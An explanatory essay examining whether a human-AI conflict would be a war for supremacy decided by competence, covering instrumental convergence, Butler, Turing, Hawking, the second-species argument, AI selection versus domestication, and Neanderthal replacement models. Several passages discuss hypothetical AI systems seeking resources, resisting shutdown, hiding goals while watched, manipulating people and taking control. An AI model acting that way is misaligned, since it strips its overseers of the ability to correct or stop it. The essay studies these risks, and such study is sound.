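# Would a conflict with AI be a war for supremacy decided by competence?

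## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

Conflict between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject of AI safety research, military theory and much fiction. In the familiar version, machines become more capable than people, the two fight for dominance, and the more capable side wins. Writers have worried about some form of this since the 1860s, long before electronic computers. The picture still shapes arguments about AI, even among people who think the danger is exaggerated, because they are often thinking of killer robots.

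"Conflict with AI" can mean a war in which human armies use AI against each other, or one in which AI systems are themselves the opponent. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, an essay from the Marine Corps University Press, describes how the first could lead to the second. At first, a person approves anything significant that the machine does (the "human in the loop"). Later, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt (the "human on the loop"). As weapons get faster, the person drops out of the decision, and he expects that there will eventually be weapons that "can decide against what we wish". A war between humans and machines would require systems of that kind, with aims of their own.

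### Goals, competence and power

Most of the arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the mental work humans can and pursue long-term plans. Zweibelson's definition of general AI is stricter, requiring a system to equal or exceed human ability at any task in any domain, even as circumstances change. He contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats the best human players but would fail if the rules changed. The less strict definition is enough for thinking about conflict, because a system that was very good at planning, persuading and breaking into computers would be a serious opponent even if it were bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

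An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it affects, whether or not it means them harm. Suppose a system runs a factory and aims only to raise output. If the factory pollutes the water downstream, the system is misaligned with the people who drink it, even though none of its goals concern them.

The usual explanation for why such a system would seek land, money or its own survival is instrumental convergence. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and nearly all are harder to reach after someone has switched the system off. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to predict rainfall would predict better with more computers, more weather stations and the money to buy them. It would predict nothing if its operators shut it down. If it plans far enough ahead, it therefore has a reason to gather resources and keep running. A system whose only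 goal is to prove theorems would have the same two sub-goals, which is why researchers speak of convergence.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short version of this argument in October 2015, in answers to Reddit users that Max Tegmark published for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A biologist asked him why AI would behave like a rival species, when species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have fitted them to reproduce and spread, and AI has no such past. Hawking agreed that a designed system can in principle have any goals. But he replied, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever other goal it had, and that this could cause problems for the humans whose resources it took.

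The reply meets the biologist's objection, but it is an argument about tendencies. It works best for a system that pursues a goal over a long time and can always use more resources. A system that only has to book one train ticket gains nothing from a second data centre. The argument also gives no reason to expect force in particular, since an AI system could instead buy resources, steal them or persuade people to give them up. (Theorists of war use a bargaining model to explain why two parties fight when a deal is available.) Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect clashes of interest, but these are common and most never come close to war.

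People easily confuse competence with power. Competence is how well an agent achieves goals across many tasks, by planning, persuading, inventing and acting. Power is the ability to get one's way against others, and it depends on competence but also on numbers, resources, allies and position. A restaurant's cook may be better than its owner at planning menus, charming suppliers, training staff, inventing dishes and nearly everything else the business needs. But the owner has more power if he holds the lease and the bank account and can dismiss her. If the rest of the staff would leave with her, she would have more power than before without being any more competent.

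Supremacy means lasting control over what happens to the other side and to the world's resources. The owner has some power over the cook, but nothing like this control, because the cook can take a job across the road.

A supremacy war is a large, sustained, violent conflict between two sides over which will have supremacy. Zweibelson also treats war as organised violence, and as a human invention, but he adds that machines might turn it into something its inventors could not recognise. That may be so, but if "war" covers every process by which machines might gain supremacy, then saying there will be a war adds nothing to saying that machines will gain supremacy.

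### The four claims in the picture

With these terms in hand, the picture of a war for supremacy comes apart into four claims:

1. There are two sides, humans and machines.
2. They contend for supremacy.
3. They fight.
4. Relative competence decides the outcome.

Any of these can be true while the rest are false. Humans and machines might form two camps that haggle over electricity for centuries, on terms set by whoever owns the power stations, with neither trying to rule the other. Two companies, each made up of people and AI systems, might compete for supremacy, and the one with richer backers might win without violence. Two forces, each with human soldiers and armed robots, might fight over a single data centre with nothing larger at stake, and the one with more ammunition might win regardless of skill. Competence might decide everything in a world with no camps, no fighting and nobody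 seeking control, because thousands of separate employers each give the next job to whoever does it best.

The full picture is true only if all four claims are, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance and treats them as independent should give the full picture about 24 per cent. The claims are surely not independent; for example, a contest for supremacy makes fighting more likely, which raises that figure. But someone who is confident of three claims and doubtful of one should still doubt the full picture, because it can be no more probable than the doubtful claim.

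### Butler, Turing and Hawking

The idea goes back to Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius". Butler asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. He argued that machines had advanced much faster than animals and plants. People kept and improved the designs that served them, so usefulness to man did for machines what natural selection did for living things. Inventors were also adding daily to the machines' self-regulating, self-acting power, which Butler thought would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race".

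Butler's letter is partly a joke, with a footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe and a passage in which he looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines. But his account of how supremacy passes from humans to machines is worth taking seriously because it involves no battle. In his account, machines gain ground "day by day" as more people spend their lives tending and improving them. Butler expects humans to end up as horses and dogs are now, domesticated and probably better off for it. He thinks the machines will treat humans kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. Until machines can reproduce without help, he writes, the interests of the two races are inseparable.

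Near the end of the letter, he demands that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that every machine be destroyed. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he takes this as proof that the servitude has already begun.

Butler claims that there are two sides, though his depend on each other, and he claims without reservation that supremacy is at stake. He proposes war as a remedy, which humans would start early, while they still could, to stop a transfer of supremacy that would otherwise happen peacefully. His view of competence is less clear. His machines do grow more capable, but they gain their hold over people through human dependence, and people can come to depend on a thing that isn't clever. It is also odd that he wants to destroy masters under whom he thinks people would probably live better. The demand makes sense only if losing control is itself the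 harm, however kind the new rulers are, and his words "bondage" and "servitude" suggest that he (or Cellarius) thought so.

The letter grew into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagines a country that had acted on the letter's advice. In a later preface, Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, a learned professor proves that machines will supplant mankind, and the country is persuaded to destroy all but its oldest machinery. The war that follows is about whether machines shall be supreme, but it is fought between two parties of humans, machinists and anti-machinists, and the machines join neither. It lasts for years and is said to kill half the population. The anti-machinists win, after using every improved weapon they can get. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, later made a serious forecast of a war along much the same lines.

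The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) applied Butler's idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and reasoned that they would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

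Turing uses "therefore" to go straight from greater ability to control, without describing an uprising, a handover or even a motive in between. This is very nearly the claim that competence decides the outcome, along with a claim that machines end up supreme. He speaks of "the machines" as one body, which comes close to the claim that there are two sides, but he does not say that they would act together against people, and he describes no fighting. Oddly, he cites Butler for the conclusion but leaves out Butler's reason for it, which was people's dependence on machines.

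Some critics think the contest between humans and AI is just a way of talking that AI research picked up from Turing. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It found that many still start from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and that researchers still measure progress by matching humans against machines. It argues that this frame anthropomorphises AI and creates a competition by applying one engineer's notion of capability to both people and machines. The criticism has some merit, because a score in a match measures only competence at that match, and going from "machines beat us at it" to "machines will beat us" ignores power. But the idea of such a contest is older than the imitation game, since Butler described machines succeeding humans almost ninety years earlier.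 The criticism also does not apply to instrumental convergence, which does not assume human-like rivalry, only a system that plans and pursues a goal.

Hawking also rejected the idea of AI as a human-like villain. In one of the questions in Tegmark's collection, a teacher described repeatedly having "The Terminator Conversation" with his classes and telling students that software has no motives and no evil morality. Hawking answered, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with ours. He compared such an AI to a person in charge of a green hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but destroys an anthill by flooding the area.

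Hawking's warning has two conditions, great competence and goals that conflict with ours, so it doesn't cover a very competent system with compatible goals. People sometimes shorten it to "competence is the danger", which leaves out the second condition. Of the four claims, he makes the one about competence, in that qualified form. He implies supremacy, since the engineer has complete control over the ants' fate, but nobody in the story competes for supremacy. There is no fight, and there aren't two sides in any ordinary sense, because the engineer is not opposing the ants. Elsewhere in the same answers he describes a different conflict, between people, in which the owners of the machines keep the wealth the machines produce and most people end up miserably poor.

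Hawking's anthill analogy also rests on an assumption. The engineer can flood the valley because she has a budget, a workforce, a permit and a dam, and Hawking puts her in charge of the project from the start. Her intelligence alone would not have flooded it. Neither Hawking's analogy nor Turing's "therefore" explains how an AI system might get from being able to design the dam to being in charge of it. The analogies with animals, Butler's horses and dogs as well as Hawking's ants, are meant to fill this gap. The argument is that humans came to rule other species through intelligence, so more intelligent machines could come to rule humans. The first half of that argument is a claim about the past, and there is evidence to test it against.

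## Did intelligence give humans power over other species?

Researchers call this the second-species argument. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put the worry in 2020 as humanity becoming only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page whose title abbreviates "existential risk", sets the argument out in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
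2. So if a "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours comes along, humans will no longer control what happens, and most of what could have been good about the future will be lost.
3. AI will become the "species" with the best cognitive abilities.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans dominate other species. Where people and animals want the same land, people usually get it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, say that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. People disagree about why humans dominate, and about whether this shows that AI could dominate us. Applying the comparison to AI also assumes that machines in control would waste the future. Whether they would depends on their goals as well as their abilities.

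In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. *Domination*, Butterick's essay on AI risk, quotes the main passage, which says that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell gives the reasoning he thinks lay behind Turing's "therefore", which is that our power over the world comes from our intelligence, so systems with more intelligence would have more power.

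Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a version with chimpanzees. Their fate is in human hands, and some people argue that this is mainly because humans are more intelligent, since they certainly aren't stronger. So chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, and humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he points out, but the fate of the mice was never in their hands. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. (He adds that whether this control will be good enough is a further question.)

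In a later essay, Carlsmith cut the argument down to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", and the conclusion "That's scary". He still thinks the logic is very far from airtight, but he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. The short version is more persuasive than the long one because it assumes that AGIs would have greater power, when the argument was supposed to show that this follows from greater intelligence. Carlsmith also regrets that the story presents the newcomers as competitors from the start, since two species can meet in other ways, such as when a film-maker made friends with an octopus.

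### Intelligent animals and powerful ones

If intelligence generally brought power, the more intelligent of two species would usually dominate the other. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't clearly dominated them, and that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence brings power only past some threshold, such as language or the ability to keep inventing new tools, and that only humans have crossed it. This is plausible, but it leaves humans as the only example, and we can't tell from one example whether a mind well past the threshold would gain as much power over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees by crossing it, or only a little.

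Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts the value of intelligence on other grounds. He accepts that humans dominate and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary power, but he thinks it may be a poor way for a species to last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. That is roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces dangers of its own making. This does little to weaken the second-species argument, because outlasting other species is different from ruling them. But it bears on supremacy, which means *lasting* control, since human dominance may be only some thousands of years old and could turn out to be brief.

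Butterick says he meets people of superior intelligence all the time and doesn't fear them, and that if something could control him by other means, its intelligence would be irrelevant. He expects that an AI system able to dominate humans would be "brutally stupid" and would work by manipulating people with messages. A stupid system might be able to do this, much as Butler's machines gained their hold through dependence, but a system that reliably got people to do what it needed would be competent at persuasion, even if it was bad at other things.

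### Reasoning, culture and cooperation

The word "intelligence" also covers several possible explanations. Humans might dominate other species because each person reasons well, because people learn what earlier generations worked out, or because thousands of strangers can cooperate on a shared plan.

A person who had to work everything out alone would not be very formidable. A clever adult stranded on an Arctic coast in winter, who had never seen a fur coat, a harpoon or an oil lamp, would have to invent all three before he froze. People who grew up there would manage much better, even if they were worse at puzzles, because their ancestors had learned how to survive there and passed that knowledge on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made perhaps the best-known case that this cultural inheritance explains human success. Carlsmith cites Henrich's work on how humans struggle without cultural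 learning, and thinks a chimpanzee would probably do better in many places than one person with no help and no education. Boudry and Friederich also cite Henrich when they write that humans came to dominate stronger and faster animals through intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence".

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans have more general intelligence than other apes or a special talent for learning from each other. If the difference is general intelligence, children too young for school should beat apes at every kind of problem. If it is a talent for learning from others, they should be ahead mainly on social problems. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children of about two and a half. The apes lived in animal sanctuaries and were 3 to 21 years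 old, and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

Half of the battery covered the physical world, testing how subjects dealt with space, quantity and causes. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, this included working out what had made a sound and what a tool was good for. The other half was social, and tested whether subjects could copy a solution, communicate without words and interpret other individuals' behaviour. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans just have more general intelligence. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes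 one task in which food was placed inside a tube. The apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children watched how the experimenter opened it and did the same.

The result for the physical tasks is less certain than the one for the social tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys scored largely like apes. Monkeys may reason about objects as well as apes do, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the difference. If the tests are too coarse, they may also have missed a difference between apes and children. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, some other studies have found children ahead on physical tasks too.

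Adults, not two-year-olds, hold humanity's power over other species. Adults reason about the physical world far better than any chimpanzee, but they have also spent decades learning from other people, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is in the brain. Evolution may also have linked individual reasoning with learning from others. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of two species, the Sumatran, which is sociable in the wild, and the more solitary Bornean. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems, which fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve to be more intelligent individually. If that happened to humans too, individual reasoning and culture are not really rival explanations.

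The case for culture and cooperation is strongest for the later part of human history. By Klotz's figures, the human population grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to over eight billion today. A baby born 70,000 years ago was probably much like a baby born now. The biggest changes were in how much people knew and how many of them could work together. So the first premise is roughly right if "cognitive abilities" includes the ability to build up knowledge and organise, and probably wrong if it means how well one person thinks.

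### What machines could inherit

AI Impacts lists culture among the counterarguments to the second-species argument. It is a good counterargument to the version in which a single brilliant machine, starting with nothing, outwits humanity as a human might outwit a chimpanzee. If humans' power over other species came from culture, such a machine would be in much the same position as the man on the Arctic coast.

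But companies train language models on human writing, so these systems start with much of what people have recorded. A child needs twenty years to absorb a small part of it. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are also much easier to duplicate than brains, and that information moves between them more easily. A surgeon who discovers a better way to tie a knot has to teach it to each trainee, and some will learn it badly. If an AI system learned something equally useful, its operators could copy the improved system ten thousand times. If learning from each other is what put humans ahead of other apes, it is worrying that machines could be good at it too. The cultural explanation might make the second-species argument stronger.

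Human cooperation makes it harder for AI systems to gain power over people. Carlsmith points out that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, though he adds that AI systems can form groups and build technology too. If groups are what matter, it is better to compare what AI systems could do together with what human organisations could do, helped by all the AI systems still working for them, than to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than any human. Human culture also includes much that isn't written down or can't be copied, such as mines, ports, courts and the habit of trusting a bank. A system that has read every manual about power stations would still have to buy one, seize one or persuade the owners to let it run theirs.

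### Extinction without a war

The most serious thing humans have done with their power over other species is wipe some of them out. For large mammals, the main evidence is timing. Many of the largest species in Australia disappeared in the millennia after people arrived, and the same happened much later in the Americas. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, lost fewer. The climate was also changing when the American animals died out, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused. Recent cases are clearer. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows, slow relatives of the manatee that could weigh several tonnes, within about thirty years of Europeans first describing the species in 1741.

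Hunters killed the sea cow for meat, not for supremacy. Farmers clear forests because they want the land, and the animals that lived there may starve even though nobody attacked them. Some animals fought back when people attacked them, but none was trying to rule humans, and the people who killed them were seldom trying to rule the animals. Russell describes the danger from AI in similar terms. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems could overpower their creators and leave human civilisation as "collateral damage".

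This history therefore supports the claim that competence can decide which species controls the other, at least if competence includes culture and organisation. It doesn't support the claim that the two sides fight a war. However, the lack of a war may be due more to the animals' limits than to how a more capable species behaves. Sea cows couldn't work out what was happening, warn each other or build defences. Humans could do all of these things, so what would have been a hunt against animals might become a war against us.

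Extinction isn't the usual outcome either. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that agents with conflicting goals, including different species, have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic for either. Rats and crows do well around people, but that is because they can live on what people leave behind and because people have never found it worth the trouble to get rid of them all. Humans are used to being in charge, so surviving for similar reasons would be little comfort to them.

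### Would machines want to rule?

Even if intelligence lets a species rule, it might not make the species want to. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was for many years a senior AI researcher at Meta, has repeatedly made this objection. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quotes him as saying that AI systems won't have self-preservation instincts or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". In a later social media post, LeCun argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, but that orangutans, which are very intelligent, don't because they aren't social. Sumatran orangutans are fairly sociable, however, according to Forss and colleagues. LeCun added that the most intelligent humans don't dominate the others, and that a politician's staff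 are often smarter than the politician but mostly don't want the job. He expects engineers to design AI systems to be like those staff.

LeCun is right that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things, even if they evolved together in our ancestors. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two leading accounts of why human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. In the first, people needed larger brains to outwit each other, and in the second, to learn from each other. If the first account is right, scheming and intelligence have a shared history in humans, but engineers might still be able to build one without the other.

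Russell replies that a machine needs no instinct for survival or dominance, because such drives arise "as subgoals of any objective we do build in", an idea known as instrumental convergence. So a system could seek control without wanting to dominate for its own sake. Russell sometimes makes a stronger claim. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes *Human Compatible* as saying that the acquisition of resources continues "without limit", which is too strong for a system with a small task.

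LeCun's staff member may be safe because she has few ambitions, or because she wants roughly what the politician wants. If she cared deeply about a policy he was about to block, her not wanting his job would be less reassuring. So LeCun's objection depends on whether engineers can give AI systems goals that are either modest or close to ours. Russell thinks they could in principle. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and would therefore defer to them and let people switch them off. He and LeCun agree that someone could build a very intelligent machine that doesn't try to dominate, but they disagree about whether present methods would produce one.

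Russell gave another reason for doubt in his 2024 talk. Companies train language models to imitate human behaviour, and he argued that a system that does this well is likely to end up with human-like goals. His example was AI systems that try to convince people to marry them. If he is right, machines could acquire the drives that LeCun traces to social evolution by learning from human writing. The marriage example is fairly weak evidence of this, since a system can produce a suitor's words without having any lasting goal. But it does count against the claim that a machine could have human drives only if someone deliberately built them in.

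### Selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will come to seek power because they will evolve by natural selection. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. He expects that competing companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents, and that these will tend to deceive and seek power.

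Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have produced many meek, obedient kinds of dog, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Selection favours selfishness when it is blind, but breeders choose the parents with foresight. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

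Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies has to spoil this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. The comparison is helpful but rather generous to AI. An air crash is public, and investigators can usually find the cause, but an AI system that behaves well while its developers are watching might have goals that they can't detect and so can't select against. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which their paper leaves out and which doesn't depend on an AI system having selfish predecessors.

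Boudry and Friederich are also careful not to equate "domesticated" with "safe". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who argues that people will make AI to serve them, just as they bred domestic animals to serve them. The survey replies sarcastically that dogs and humans raised in domesticating environments have of course never been dangerous. Boudry and Friederich would agree with the survey's point. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

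Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist anyone who tries to switch them off. But Boudry and Friederich think it more likely that very intelligent systems outside human control would plan their own development, having no reason to leave it to blind selection. That still wouldn't be domestication by humans, and how the systems treated people would depend on the goals they had when they took over the planning.

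Hendrycks's argument therefore gives a reason to keep control over how AI systems copy themselves, but little reason to expect that systems under that control will turn selfish. Domestication doesn't guarantee that humans stay in charge, though. Butler's machines were also domesticated, since people kept and improved the useful ones, and he still expected them to gain supremacy.

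## Did modern humans replace the Neanderthals by being more capable?

Neanderthals, unlike sea cows, could probably plan a defence. They were humans with brains about as large as ours, and they hunted big animals and made glue. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe. This is the only well-studied case of one kind of human replacing another, so it is a better test of the second-species argument than gorillas or ants.

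### Dates and DNA

Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, put the arrival of modern humans in Europe at more than 45,000 years ago, which gives an overlap with Neanderthals of at least 5,000 years. The overlap may have been much shorter in any one valley, and some of the dates are disputed. Some researchers date the last Neanderthals in Spain and Portugal to about 30,000 years ago. But *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) cites researchers who have since argued that modern carbon contaminated those samples, and that the youngest sites are 41,000 to 42,000 years old.

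The two populations also had children together. Sümer and colleagues estimate that everyone of non-African descent has Neanderthal ancestry from mixing between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, and that it makes up 2 to 3 per cent of their ancestry today. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* gives an average of about 2 per cent, with individuals ranging from 1 to 4 per cent.

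Modern humans did not always succeed. Sümer and colleagues sequenced the genomes of people from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, who belonged to a single population of perhaps 300 that left no detectable descendants. Modern humans may also have failed earlier in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reports that they lived there between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, but that all the known fossils from the next 33,000 years are Neanderthal. If modern humans were simply superior, it is hard to see why they didn't replace the Neanderthals the first time.

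### Were modern humans more capable?

The traditional answer is that modern humans had better minds, and therefore better weapons, language and plans. Villa and Roebroeks examined eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' end, most of which assume that Neanderthals were worse at something. They compared Neanderthal sites with sites that modern humans left in Africa and south-west Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They excluded later sites, such as those of the cave painters who came after the Neanderthals, because lacking later inventions would not show that Neanderthals were less capable.

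Villa and Roebroeks found no adequate archaeological support for any of the eleven hypotheses. For example, one held that only modern humans could make complex glues for fixing stone tools to handles, which takes planning and careful use of fire. But Neanderthals were making pitch about 200,000 years ago by heating birch bark to between 340 and 400°C without letting air in. Another held that Neanderthals lived on a narrow diet of large animals, but at several sites they also ate birds, rabbits, plants and food from the water. Modern humans may have arrived with bows or spear-throwers, but Villa and Roebroeks found no solid evidence that they did.

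This makes a large difference in ability hard to believe. It doesn't rule out a small one, and Villa and Roebroeks limit their claim to abilities that archaeologists can detect. Archaeologists can't tell from stones and bones how well people remembered a route, or whether neighbours fed a family whose hunter had broken his leg.

Modern humans might also have had an advantage in culture rather than in individual intelligence. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) models two populations whose members could be equally intelligent but which had different levels of culture, or roughly how much useful knowledge and technique each had built up. Culture and population size affect each other in the model, so a growing population could support more culture, which would add to its advantage (Stanford University,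 *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016). A small group of modern humans in the model could therefore push out a larger Neanderthal population. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, probably because the Neanderthals then had less time to catch up.

Gilpin and colleagues reported that most archaeologists at the time credited modern humans with a higher level of culture than Neanderthals, but that a sizable minority disagreed. Their model can't settle that dispute because it assumes a difference in culture and calculates what would follow.

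### How a small advantage replaces a population

The ecological principle behind such models is competitive exclusion: if two populations live on the same limited resource, the one with a lasting advantage replaces the other. Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gives a simple version. Let N be the number of Neanderthals and C the number of modern humans:

dN/dt = N(F − β)

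dC/dt = C(F − sβ)

F = α − δ(N + C)

The birth rate, F, is the same for both groups. It starts at a maximum, α, and falls by δ for each additional person, because everyone eats from the same food supply. Neanderthals die at rate β, and modern humans at the slightly lower rate sβ, where s is just below 1. When the total population is large enough that modern human births only just match modern human deaths, Neanderthal deaths already exceed Neanderthal births, so there is no population size at which both groups can hold steady.

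Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes F and gives

N/C = A₀e^(−β(1−s)t)

where A₀ is the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans at the start. The ratio keeps falling at the same rate in good years and bad, because food affects both populations equally.

Flores calculates that modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals in 5,000 to 10,000 years with a death rate only 0.3 to 0.8 per cent lower. His estimate is too low because he counts the Neanderthals as extinct once their ratio to modern humans has fallen to about 37 per cent of its starting value. For that ratio to fall a thousandfold in the same time, the difference in death rates would have to be about seven times as large, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent. Even a difference of that size would be very hard to detect from bones and tools.

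Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region can feed 10,000 people and is home to 9,000 Neanderthals and 1,000 modern humans. The modern human population grows 2 per cent faster per generation, and a generation lasts 25 years. After 200 generations, or 5,000 years, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals has risen by a factor of 1.02²⁰⁰, which is about 52.

| Generations | Years | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
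|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 5,540 | 4,460 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,464 | 8,536 |
| 300 | 7,500 | 231 | 9,769 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 33 | 9,967 |

In the first generation, the Neanderthal population falls by about 18 people out of 9,000, too few for anyone alive at the time to notice. The decline doesn't require any attacks, because modern humans might just find berries slightly sooner or lose slightly fewer babies in winter. *Living on the edge*, which models Neanderthal populations by age, gives similar results for a fall in survival among the youngest children. A fall of under 1.5 per cent leads to extinction in less than 2,000 years, and one of 0.4 per cent in about 10,000 years.

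The advantage has to last, though, and the two populations have to need the same things. A more general pair of equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, allows for partial overlap. The equation for the first population is

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)

where r₁ is how fast it grows when there is plenty of room, K₁ is how many of its members the region can feed, and a is how much of their supply each member of the second population uses up. If a is 1, a newcomer costs them as much as one more of their own would. If a is 0, the newcomers make no difference to them. When each population limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, both survive. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar niches, which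 suggests that a was fairly high.

### Replacement without any advantage

Marcus Feldman, one of the three researchers behind the culture model, co-published a rival model a year later. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) assumed that neither population had any advantage. At each step of their simulation, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band in the same region, from either population, takes over its territory. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa.

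In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the number of Neanderthal bands in Europe drifts up and down by chance. If modern humans in Europe die out, more arrive later from Africa, but if the Neanderthals die out, there are none elsewhere to replace them. So given enough time, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals. When the model also lets Neanderthals migrate to Africa, replacement is still extremely likely as long as Africa has the larger population.

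Kolodny and Feldman then asked whether chance would have had enough time, taking 12,000 years as the period of coexistence. With 5,000 people living in bands of 50, they would reject their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. The model is harder to defend if the overlap was closer to 5,000 years, because chance would have had less time to produce the replacement. They offer the model as a null hypothesis, the default unless evidence supports a more complicated explanation, and don't claim to have shown that modern humans lacked an advantage. The model does show that replacement alone doesn't prove superior ability.

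In this model, modern humans win because their numbers and position give them power, not because they are more competent. Someone who favours the cultural explanation could reply that Africa may have had more people because its people were better at feeding themselves. That is possible, but Africa was also larger and mostly warmer.

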